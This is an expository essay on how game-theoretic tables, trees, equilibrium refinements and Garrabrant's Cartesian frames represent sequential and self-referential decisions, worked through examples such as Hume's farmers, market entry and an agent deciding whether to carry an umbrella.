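# Can game-theoretic formalisms represent sequential and self-referential decision structure?

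## The question, and the basic vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, traces it to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1913 and John von Neumann in 1928, followed by a 1944 book by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its simplest model is a table. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, each without seeing the other's choice, and the cell where the two meet gives the result.

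Many decisions differ from the case of two people choosing at once. Some are made in sequence, with one person seeing what another has done. Some set one part of a person against another, or today's self against next year's. In others, the result depends on a prediction of the decision, or on a proof or belief about it, so the decision is one of its own inputs. Can the table, or any of the models developed around it, represent these decisions?

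In a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user sancho framed this question as one about "vertical" decision problems, rather than "horizontal" ones such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and proposed studying it with Cartesian frames, a formalism for what an agent can control and observe. The post doesn't define either term. One interpretation is that "horizontal" problems involve choices that sit side by side, while "vertical" problems involve choices that stack up in time, inside one agent, or on top of a model of themselves.

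### One game as a table

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, two accomplices sit in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

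The story matters less than the payoffs, and a version without the prison is easier to compute with. Row and Column can each cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player who does it 1 and gives the other player 2. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

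If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way defection is better by exactly 1, because it saves the cost of cooperating and has no effect on what Column hands over. Column can reason identically, and so they both end up with 0 where they could both have had 1. (Textbooks often use other numbers. The table that Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, prints is this one with 1 added to every payoff, which leaves everybody's preferences as they were.)

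A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation the player could tell apart from the others. In this game each player faces a single situation, so a strategy is just "cooperate" or "defect", but in longer games the difference between a strategy and a move matters. An outcome is what happens once every player has a strategy, and a payoff is a number for how much a player likes that outcome. Game theorists call the whole table the normal form of the game.

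A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn the player more, given what the others are playing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

We can also describe an equilibrium as a fixed point, which is an input that a function returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. In an example from Osborne, two players each name a non-negative number, and a player who names a when the other names b earns a × (c + b − a), where c is a positive constant. Maximizing this over a gives (c + b)/2 as the best response to b. If c is 6, the best response to 2 is 4, the best response to 4 is 5, and the best response to 6 is 6. So if both players name 6, each is doing the best they can given the other's number, and no other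 pair of numbers has this property. In general, the Nash equilibria are the fixed points of the function that takes a combination of strategies and returns everyone's best responses to it.

Such a function need not have a fixed point. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player shows heads with probability one half.

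### What the table takes for granted

Bonanno defines a game-frame in strategic form as a list of players, a set of strategies for each, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. This definition contains two substantial assumptions.

The function is defined for every combination of choices, so Row has the same two options whatever Column picks, and Column has the same two whatever Row picks. Because it is a function, it assigns exactly one outcome to each combination.

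The remaining assumption, that nobody learns anything midway, comes from how people read the table and appears nowhere in the formula. *A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) describes players who choose their plans "once and for all", simultaneously and without being told anyone else's plan. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) lists simultaneous choice first among the basic assumptions. Osborne is the most explicit about the assumption's source, saying that the model has no temporal dimension and that it is the solution concepts that presuppose players who commit independently, before they know what anyone else is doing. A table can therefore look correct while describing a situation in which a player did learn something midway.

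For two prisoners in separate cells all of this is reasonable. The trouble starts with other cases.

### A sequence

David Hume described two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help at harvest, but neither has any kindness for the other, and both lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security". Using the payoffs above, the first farmer decides whether to help, which would lower his own payoff by 1 and raise his neighbour's by 2. The second farmer sees what the first did and then faces the same decision.

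A game tree shows the situation as it unfolds, with a point for each decision, a branch for each move and the payoffs at the tips. To show what players know, the tree also marks information sets, which are groups of points that the player to move cannot tell apart. A tree with these marks is the extensive form of the game. Hume's second farmer has two decision points, one after the first farmer helps and one after the first farmer refuses, and can tell them apart, so each is an information set by itself. If the second farmer had to decide without knowing what the first had done, the two points would form one information set, and the tree would show the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma again.

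Since a strategy must name a move for every information set, the second farmer has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies, which gives a wider table:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **First defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |

So the table can represent a sequence of moves if we treat the second farmer as choosing a whole plan before the first farmer moves. In this version, defecting is no longer the first farmer's better choice against every plan, since against a copier the first farmer gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. But in the only Nash equilibrium, the first farmer still defects and the second plans to defect whatever the first does.

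### A quarrel inside one person

Gregory Kavka suggested in 1991 that a single person's inner conflict might work like a game between "subagents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who wants a snack. The health-conscious side, Arnold, ranks a granola bar first, then orange sherbet, then nothing, then chocolate gelato. The taste-conscious side, Eppie, ranks gelato first, then sherbet, then nothing, then granola. Each can insist or give way. If both give way, the person buys sherbet; if only one insists, that side gets its favourite; if both insist, the person buys nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better by insisting whatever the other does, but both would prefer sherbet to the nothing they get when both insist.

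The table fits, perhaps too neatly. Arnold and Eppie share a brain, a memory and a wallet, so it is far from obvious that either could insist regardless of what the other did. The modeller assumes that freedom, and also assumes that there are two players. One could equally say that a single person weighs health against taste and buys whatever scores highest overall, in which case there is no game.

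One can also divide a person by time, treating each day's self as a separate player. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a patient attached to a medical device may turn up an electric current by an imperceptible step once a day for ten years, collecting a thousand dollars each time. Every step looks worth taking, but by the end the patient would give back all the money to be rid of the pain. This resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with over three thousand players, except that each self knows what the earlier ones did. The assumption that nobody learns anything midway therefore fails, as does the assumption that the parts choose freely.

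### A decision that depends on itself

If Column is an exact replica of Row, built so that the two necessarily make the same choice, the table still includes the cells where one cooperates and the other defects, but no play of the game can reach them. In the remaining cells, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, which is an argument for cooperating. The argument for defecting is that Row's choice does not cause the replica's, and Row gets 1 more by defecting whatever the replica does. Philosophers have had the same argument over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled or not filled a box according to its forecast of the player's choice, and both sides still have defenders. The table can't settle the matter because it assumes that the two choices are independent, which is the point in dispute.

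When players respond directly to each other's intentions, their strategies may not determine a single outcome. If Row adopts "do the same as Column" and Column adopts "do the opposite of Row", no cell fits, because Row's strategy requires the two actions to match and Column's requires them to differ. If both adopt "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit.

Both failures can be described using fixed points. A move by Row is a fixed point if Column's reply to it would lead Row to make the same move again. A copier and a contrarian have no fixed point because every move comes back reversed, while two copiers have two because every move comes back unchanged. In Matching Pennies, the players can't settle on a choice, but every pair of choices still produces a winner. Here, a pair of strategies produces either no result or more than one, so the table's function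 has no definite value for that cell. Hume's farmers could include a copier without this problem only because one of them had already moved.

### What it means to represent a decision

People who claim that one model represents another can mean different things. The weakest claim is that both models have the same reachable outcomes. The wide table for Hume's farmers meets this standard because every path through the tree appears in some cell, and every cell corresponds to a path.

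A more demanding claim is that the model preserves the facts about who can know and do what. *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2017) gives a small example of how such facts can be lost. In the first game, Alice can end play at outcome 1 or let Bob choose between 2 and 3. In the second, Bob first chooses whether 2 or 3 will be on offer, and Alice then chooses between that outcome and 1. Both games have the same reachable outcomes and give each player the same powers in the usual sense, meaning the sets of outcomes within which that player can force the result to fall. But in the second game Alice has a plan that rules out 3 and lets Bob's move decide between 1 and 2, while in the first she can rule out 3 only by choosing 1. A list of what each player can force doesn't record this difference in what Alice can leave to Bob.

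The order of moves may matter to players even when nobody observes the moves. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) remark in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* that if two players move in sequence and the second does not know what the first did, only the first has reason to worry about spies.

Another claim is that the model preserves the rational choice. *Game Theory* illustrates why this is a separate claim with a television show in which two contestants each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share it; if only one steals, she takes everything; if both steal, both get nothing. A contestant who cares only about her own money has no reason to split. A contestant who ranks a fair division above all, and would rather the other get something than nothing, should split whatever the other does. The outcomes and information are the same in both cases,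 but the contestants' different preferences make opposite choices right.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives a precise version of this test. Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's strategies in one can be paired off with that player's strategies in the other so that all payoffs agree. A solution of either game then yields a solution of the other. This condition is stricter than some purposes require. For example, Osborne's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same best responses as the one above, but the two are not strategically equivalent because of the added 1.

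What counts as preserving the rational choice also depends on one's theory of rational choice. Suppose two people in separate rooms, one with two buttons and the other with four, press simultaneously and receive the payoffs in the farmers' table. Their game has the same Nash equilibria as the farmers', but neither person sees what the other does. Battigalli and colleagues point out that a game in which everyone sees every move can share a normal form with a simultaneous game in this way, and that some well-known solution concepts depend on more than the normal form. The table is enough to find the Nash equilibria, but one needs the tree to tell whether the second farmer saw the first farmer's move.

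## Turning a sequence of moves into a table, and what is lost

Any finite game tree can be converted mechanically into a table. A player's strategy specifies one move at each of that player's information sets, and the table lists every strategy for every player. Each cell represents one combination of strategies, one per player. Following the moves they prescribe from the root of the tree leads to a tip, and the payoffs at that tip go in the cell.

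In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma that Hume's farmers play, suppose the second farmer plans to copy the first. If the first cooperates, the second does too, and the payoffs are 1, 1. If the first defects, so does the second, and the payoffs are 0, 0. The second farmer's plan includes a move for each case, but any one play of the game uses only one of them, so each of the game's four endings appears twice in the table's eight cells.

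The unused half of a plan still affects the analysis, because it makes cooperation the first farmer's best response to a copier. But if the first farmer cooperates, the second gets 2 by switching to "always defect" and only 1 by copying, so that pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. If players may randomise, there are other equilibria besides the one in which the second farmer always defects. In these, the second farmer mixes "always defect" with "copy", playing "copy" with probability at most one half, and both farmers still defect.

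Tables grow quickly with the number of turns. A player with ten turns and two moves at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. In a centipede game, where two players take turns either to stop the game or to continue, most of these strategies differ only in what the player would do after stopping. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, use a three-turn centipede as their example, in which player 1 moves first, then player 2, then player 1 again. Player 1's strategies "stop, and stop later" and "stop, and continue later" lead to the same end point whatever player 2 does. Merging such duplicates gives the reduced normal form, which leaves a player with ten turns only eleven strategies: stop at one of the ten, or never stop. The farmers' table has no duplicates to merge, because each farmer moves only once.

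### A threat that looks like an equilibrium

One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, already trades. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates it, which gives each firm 1, or fights a price war, which gives each −1.

| | Accommodate if entered | Fight if entered |
|---|---|---|
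| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If neither player randomises, the table has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. In this second equilibrium, the entrant can't gain by switching, since entering would earn it −1, and the incumbent can't gain either, since it gets 2 from both plans as long as the entrant stays out. But the equilibrium rests on a threat the incumbent wouldn't carry out if the entrant came in, because accommodating would then earn it 1 and fighting would earn it −1.

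Backward induction removes the threat by solving the tree from its last decisions. The incumbent would accommodate after entry, so the entrant gets 1 by entering and 0 by staying out, and it enters. Subgame perfection extends the idea to trees in which players don't see every earlier move. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a point the mover can identify exactly, contains everything after it, and doesn't cut through any information set. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form a Nash equilibrium within every subgame. "Out, Fight" is not subgame perfect because the incumbent would do better to accommodate in the subgame that starts after entry. Among the farmers' equilibria, only the one with "always defect" is subgame perfect, since a second farmer who had received help would do better not to return it.

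Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965 and later, in a Nobel lecture, called it the simplest refinement of Nash equilibrium. A refinement discards some equilibria and adds none. The lecture describes a three-stage model of competing firms to which Selten applied the concept, together with further selection criteria. In this model, up to four competitors always form a cartel, while with six or more the probability of a cartel is below 2%. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses the concept to analyse nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement, where much again depends on whether the threat is credible.

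Now suppose the incumbent has to set its prices before learning whether the entrant has come in. Its two decision points now form one information set, and the only subgame is the whole game. The payoffs in the table are the same as before, but "Out, Fight" is now subgame perfect. So no procedure that uses only the payoffs in a table can find the subgame-perfect equilibria of the tree the table came from.

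### Changes to a tree that leave its table alone

One reply is that this difference between the two entry games shouldn't matter. *The normal form is not sufficient* recounts the traditional defence of the table, which Roger Myerson attributed to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The defence is that we can assume, without loss of generality, that players plan independently at the start of the game. A complete plan covers every contingency, so a player seems to give up nothing by making one in advance.

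In 1952 Thompson identified, in RAND's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, four simple changes to a tree that give this position a precise form:

- *Interchange.* If two players move in sequence and the second doesn't see the first's move, swap their order.
- *Coalescing.* Combine a player's consecutive moves into one. Someone who chooses x or y, and after y chooses a or b, can choose at once among x, y-then-a and y-then-b.
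- *Adding a superfluous move.* Give a player a decision that makes no difference, at a point the player can't tell apart from one where it does.
- *Inflation and deflation.* Split or merge information sets whose points differ in the player's own earlier moves.

Two finite games have the same reduced normal form exactly when a series of these changes turns one into the other, apart from the names of the strategies. Adding a superfluous move turns the original entry game into the version with prices set in advance. When the entrant stays out, the incumbent now also chooses whether to fight, without knowing that nobody has entered, and this choice does not affect the payoffs.

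In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), Kohlberg and Mertens added two changes to cover games with chance events and argued that all of these changes are "irrelevant for correct decision-makings". They concluded that a good solution concept should give the same answer for every tree with the same reduced table, and called this requirement invariance.

Deflation, one of Thompson's four changes, can merge points that a player could previously tell apart by remembering an earlier move, so it can make a player with perfect memory forgetful. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that this does alter a game's strategic features. They also showed that games in which nobody forgets anything don't need deflation, because two of the other changes and a modified version of the third are enough to turn any finite tree of this kind into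 its reduced table.

Having the same reduced table is still a standard test of whether two games are equivalent. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) uses this test with a reduction that also deletes any strategy with the same effect as randomising among others.

Invariance is desirable because subgame perfection can depend on seemingly trivial details of the tree. Suppose the entrant can come in on a small or a large scale, and the incumbent sees whether it has entered but not the scale.

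| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In, small** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **In, large** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If the entrant picks one of the three rows in a single decision, the only subgame is the whole game, and "Out, Fight" is subgame perfect. If the entrant first decides whether to enter and then chooses the scale, a subgame begins after entry. In that subgame, large beats small whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent accommodates, and "Out, Fight" is not subgame perfect. A firm's prospects seem unlikely to depend on whether it made one decision or two in a row when nobody else could observe the difference. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger say that every known refinement defined on trees is fragile in this way.

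### Finding the tree's reasoning in the table

To replace the tree, the table must provide another way to reject the incumbent's threat. This is easy in the original entry game, where accommodating earns the incumbent as much as fighting if the entrant stays out, and more if it enters. Accommodate therefore weakly dominates Fight, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Once Fight is deleted, the entrant's best choice is to enter.

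Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels (1993) generalised this approach in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*. They identified a property of information sets and subgames, strategic independence, that survives in the reduced table. The incumbent's choice of whether to fight affects the payoffs only if the entrant comes in, so the incumbent can choose as if it knew the entrant had come in. One can therefore define information sets and subgames from the table itself, and they correspond closely to those in trees. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994), in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, added an algorithm for building a tree that fits the table, if one exists. By the same reasoning, an incumbent that sets prices in advance ought to consider only the case in which its choice matters.

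If the incumbent is certain that nobody will enter, it has no reason to prefer accommodating to fighting, because both plans earn the same. But if the entrant means to stay out and comes in by mistake one time in a hundred, accommodating earns 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99 on average, and fighting earns 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 1.97. Any chance of a mistake, however small, makes accommodating the better plan and so rules out the threat to fight.

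Selten built this idea into perfect equilibrium in 1975. Each player's strategy must remain a best response to some pattern of rare mistakes by the others. This eliminates "Out, Fight" from the original entry game, but not from the version with two scales of entry. There, fighting is the incumbent's best response if mistaken small entries are more than twice as common as mistaken large ones. Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds the condition that mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are much rarer than those that reduce it less. Against an incumbent that fights, a small entry earns −2 and a large one −1, so mistaken small entries must be much rarer than mistaken large ones. The incumbent should then accommodate, and the threat fails whether the entrant makes one decision or two.

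This is an instance of a general result that Eric van Damme proved in 1984. Any proper equilibrium of a table yields a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table. In a sequential equilibrium, players have beliefs about where they are in the tree and make the best choice given those beliefs, even at points that play never reaches. So one can respect backward induction without knowing which tree the table came from. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call this comforting for those who think the normal form is enough.

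Satisfying every requirement at once has proved harder. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution that respected backward induction, survived the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, and was invariant. They proposed selecting certain sets of equilibria that they called stable. But *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) notes that some stable sets contain no sequential equilibrium, citing an example from Kohlberg and Mertens's own paper.

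When players have infinitely many options, perfect equilibrium can violate invariance. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, discuss a game in which player 1 chooses U or D, and D is always better for player 1. Player 2 picks a positive whole number or an extra option, ∞, which counts as the limit of the numbers. Options 1 and ∞ both give player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever player 1 does. Any other number n gives player 2 1/n against U and −1/n² against D. If player 1 plays D but errs with probability 1/100, player 2's best choice is 198. As errors become rarer, the best number grows, so player 2's best responses approach ∞, not 1. Player 2's only perfect strategy is therefore ∞, even though option 1 always gives the same payoffs.

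Flesch and colleagues prove that a weak form of invariance returns if players may also use "finitely additive" strategies, which can spread probability over infinitely many options so that each one has probability zero. The conditions under which stronger forms hold remain an open question. In games like this one, finding the perfect equilibria requires knowing both the payoffs and which options lie close to each other.

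### Who sees what

The arguments for the table treat outcomes with equal payoffs as the same event. In the original entry game, the two "Out" cells have equal payoffs because they represent the same tip of the tree, where the entrant stays out and the incumbent never acts. In the version where the incumbent sets prices in advance, the cells represent different events, one with low prices and one with ordinary prices, that happen to have equal payoffs. If low prices cost the incumbent something even when nobody entered, the payoffs would differ in the second version, but the original tree would still have only one "Out" tip.

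Battigalli and colleagues therefore fill the cells with paths through the tree instead of payoffs. They call two game structures behaviourally equivalent if their reduced tables match when filled in this way. Any structure can be turned into any equivalent one using only two of the standard changes, interchange and coalescing. Adding a superfluous move doesn't preserve equivalence. The two entry games have the same payoff table but are not behaviourally equivalent.

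The distinction matters for theories in which a player must respond well, given their beliefs, at each information set that their own strategy allows play to reach. Fighting fails this test when the incumbent sees the entry, because it yields −1 rather than 1, but passes when the incumbent sets prices in advance and is sure that nobody will enter. These theories treat games that differ only by coalescing moves as equivalent, so they avoid the fragility of subgame perfection while still distinguishing an incumbent that sees the entry from one that doesn't.

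Even interchange and coalescing are not always harmless. In *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, Liu (2019) rejects Kohlberg and Mertens's claim that these transformations are irrelevant, arguing that the order of decisions is part of how people reason. A player who ignores what has already happened and assumes that everyone will be rational from now on may choose differently if a decision moves from the future into the past. Interchange can also leave one information set both before and after another, so a procedure that works backward through the tree has no order to follow.

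Coalescing also matters when players reason only a few steps ahead. Battigalli (2026), in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, considers a game in which player 1 can end play, giving each player 2, or hand over to player 2. Player 2 then makes two choices in a row. One sequence of choices gives each player 7, and any other gives them nothing. In a cognitive hierarchy, the least sophisticated players choose at random, and more sophisticated ones respond to the mix of players below them. A random player 2 finds the good sequence with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so handing over has an expected payoff of 7/4, and player 1 at the next level ends play. If player 2's two choices are coalesced into a single choice from three options, the probability rises to 1/3 and the expected payoff to 7/3, so player 1 hands over.

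The full table of the original tree has four equally likely strategies, so it gives the same prediction as the tree. Reducing the table to three strategies changes the prediction but not the Nash equilibria. This change matters for experimenters, who often ask subjects to choose among reduced strategies instead of playing the game move by move.

The table can also mislead about what players learn from experience. In *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) study which patterns of play can last when players are long-lived and patient. In their model, members of large populations meet at random, play a game, see which tip of the game tree they reached, and update their beliefs about how others play. Newcomers replace those who leave.

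In one of their games, three players move in turn, and each can drop, which ends the game, or pass. Under backward induction, everybody passes. But in the tree, the first two players can also keep dropping even though the third would pass. People in the second position move so rarely that testing a pass isn't worthwhile, so they never find out what the third would do. If all three instead submit their plans at once and see each other's plans afterwards, those in the second position learn without testing that the third player passes. They then pass too, and so does the first. Both versions have the same table, but in the second the only lasting outcome is that everybody passes.

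Clark and colleagues point out that Kohlberg and Mertens's argument holds for players who face fixed and known opponents. People still learning how others play also need the right feedback. Coalescing a player's moves doesn't change that feedback, so it doesn't affect which patterns of play last. In general, though, making the table match the tree requires adding a record of which cells each player can tell apart after a play, and this record can't be worked out from the payoffs.

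Deleting dominated strategies is also questionable when players are learning. In another of their games, player 1 can stay out for 0, run a trial that loses 1 whatever player 2 does, or make a venture that earns 2 if player 2 replies with L and loses 5 if the reply is R. Player 2 can't distinguish the trial from the venture, and does better with R against the trial and L against the venture. Staying out always beats the trial, so the usual rule deletes the trial and leaves the venture with reply L as the only outcome. But a new player 1 who thinks R has a probability above 3/7 expects to lose less from the trial than from the venture, and both reveal how player 2 behaves. If most of those who enter are running trials, R is the right reply, and a population in which player 1 stays out can last.

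### What the table represents

The table meets the weakest standard of representation for any finite sequential game, since its cells contain every outcome the tree can reach. Whether it also preserves what each player can know and do depends on what the cells contain. Paths through the tree distinguish an incumbent that sees the entrant arrive from one that sets its prices in advance, but payoffs alone do not. If players see the path afterwards, it also gives learners the record they need. A reduced table of paths still omits the order of unobserved moves and whether a player made one decision or several in a row.

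Whether the table contains enough information to identify the rational choice depends on the theory of rationality. The table is enough to find Nash equilibria and check for dominance. In finite games, it is also enough to find proper equilibria, which yield solutions that respect backward induction. Finding every subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the tree.

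## Cartesian frames: what an agent can control and observe

Battigalli and colleagues fill the cells of a table with paths through the tree, so the table records what happened as well as how much each player liked it. Cartesian frames go further by dropping payoffs and filling each cell with a possible world, a description of how everything turns out. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, presented them in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020).

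A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is a set of ways the agent can be, E is a set of ways the environment can be, and the dot is a function that gives a world a · e in W for every a in A and e in E. A frame can be written as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns, and the resulting worlds as entries. A frame has only one agent, so any other players are part of the environment.

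Garrabrant avoids calling the rows actions. A row can stand for a whole strategy, or for every choice an agent makes over a year. The modeller also chooses where to draw the line between agent and environment. Rohin Shah, who summarised the posts for the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a sports team. The agent can be the whole team, with the opposing team in the environment, or a single player, with that player's teammates in the environment too.

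### From a table back to a tree

Garrabrant describes much of the project as "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games". The example is an ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other 6 or 3 out of 12, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The second player sees the offer and so has four strategies, such as "accept 6, refuse 3", which gives a table with four rows and two columns. Without its labels, the table shows only which combinations lead to the same outcome. Garrabrant wants to know how much of the game tree one can recover from this pattern, including the order of moves and what each player knew.

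Garrabrant compares this with the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who derives a diagram of what causes what from the joint probabilities of many variables. Garrabrant aims to use frames to derive control, observation, time and the parts of an agent from a table alone. The usual model, in which an agent receives an input and produces an output at each step, takes most of these as given.

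A property of the world is a subset S of W. "It rains", for example, is the set of worlds in which it rains. Four definitions describe how an agent can stand towards a property:

- *Ensurable.* Some row lies entirely inside S. That is, there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- *Preventable.* Some row lies entirely outside S. That is, there is an a in A such that a · e is not in S for any e in E.
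- *Controllable.* S is both ensurable and preventable.
- *Observable.* For any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has the option "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". That is, there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e if it is not.

Cartesian frames replace an agent's outputs with controllable properties and its inputs with observable ones. The definition of "observable" refers to the world that option a itself produces, so it doesn't specify whether the agent's choice affects S.

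### An umbrella in three kinds of weather

Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) uses the example of an agent that may carry an umbrella. The letters in each cell identify the world: u for umbrella, n for no umbrella, r for rain and s for sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **None** | nr | ns |

The agent controls {ur, us} (having an umbrella) and {nr, ns} (not having one). It observes only the two trivial properties: W, which always holds, and the empty set, which never does. To observe rain, it would need the option "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none", but the table has no row with the entries ur, ns.

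In the second version, the agent sees the weather before choosing, which adds two rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **None** | nr | ns |
| **Umbrella only if rain** | ur | ns |
| **Umbrella only if sun** | nr | us |

Now rain, {ur, nr}, and sun, {us, ns}, are both observable. The agent also controls two more properties than before: {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, in which it doesn't. An agent can control two properties without controlling their combination. This agent can control whether it has an umbrella and whether the umbrella matches the weather, but not whether both are true, because ensuring both would require making it rain.

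Observable properties combine more easily. If an agent can observe S and can observe T, it can also observe "S and T", "S or T" and "not S". An agent therefore observes everything that follows logically from what it observes. Most models instead separate what an agent senses from what it could work out.

A frame treats all four rows alike, although the first two may look like the real options and the last two like plans built from them. Garrabrant points out that one could equally start from "match the weather" and "don't match it". "Always carry an umbrella" then becomes the complicated plan, since it means matching the weather when it rains and not matching it when it's sunny.

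The third version adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, with the same world, m, in every row. The agent now controls nothing, because every property it can ensure includes m and every property it can prevent excludes m. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, or "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella".

The agent can observe rain, sun, meteor and any combination of these, eight properties in all counting the trivial ones. It counts as observing the meteor, even though the meteor strikes before the agent is born, because all its options have the same result in the meteor column, so any instruction about what to do there is carried out automatically. If we assume that no meteor comes, the column disappears and the agent regains its control.

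### The farmers and the firms

The same tests apply to the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma that Hume's farmers play. Write CD for the world in which the first farmer cooperates and the second defects, and likewise for the other three. The second farmer's frame is:

| | First cooperates | First defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | CC | DC |
| **Always defect** | CD | DD |
| **Copy** | CC | DD |
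| **Do the opposite** | CD | DC |

This table has the same structure as the second umbrella table, with the first farmer's help in place of rain. The second farmer observes whether the first has helped, and controls both their own move and whether the two moves match.

The first farmer's frame is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Its two rows are CC, CD, CC, CD and DC, DD, DD, DC. The first farmer controls only their own move. They can't observe the second farmer's move, because that would require a row such as "cooperate if the second cooperates, otherwise defect", and the frame has none. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have two-by-two frames, so each controls their own move and neither observes anything. We can therefore tell from the pattern of worlds, without labels or a tree, that one farmer responds to the other.

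Frames also distinguish the two entry games that share a payoff table. If the incumbent sees the entrant arrive, there are three worlds: the entrant stays out, it enters and the incumbent accommodates, or it enters and the incumbent fights. In this game the incumbent observes entry. Its frame needs no extra rows to show this, because the incumbent's choice makes no difference when the entrant stays out, just as the umbrella agent's choice makes no difference when the meteor strikes. If the incumbent sets prices in advance, there are four worlds, two of them without an entrant. Its frame looks like the first umbrella table, and it observes nothing.

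These results depend on which facts the worlds include. Suppose again that two people in separate rooms press buttons and receive the farmers' payoffs, where one person has two buttons and the other has four. If the worlds include only the payoffs, the person with four buttons has the second farmer's frame and counts as observing the other's choice, despite seeing nothing. If the worlds also include which of the four buttons that person pressed, there are eight worlds and neither person counts as observing anything.

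So an observable property is one the agent's options can respond to, whether or not any information reaches the agent. Garrabrant accepts this, describing the closest thing to an input in this setting as "What can I condition my choices on?" Being able to condition choices on something differs from looking at it, as one would look at a weather report. For "observable" to mean that a player saw something, the worlds must contain enough detail to rule out cases like the one with the buttons.

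### Why nothing is both observable and controllable

Consider a frame with a single column, in which option a₀ leads to world w₀ and option a₁ leads to w₁. The agent controls whether the world is w₁, but it cannot also observe this. If it could, it would have the option "a₀ if the world is w₁, otherwise a₁". If this option led to w₁, it would have the same result as a₀, so the world would be w₀. If it led to w₀, it would have the same result as a₁, so the world would be w₁. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option can exist.

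The general proof has two steps. The first shows that if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e is mixed, so that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside. Since S is observable, there is an option a that amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is not in S. If a · e is not in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are impossible, so there are no mixed columns.

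For the second step, suppose S is controllable. Then some row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed, and S is not observable. The proof needs the frame to have at least one column. In a frame with options but no columns, every property is both controllable and observable, because there is no column to violate either condition.

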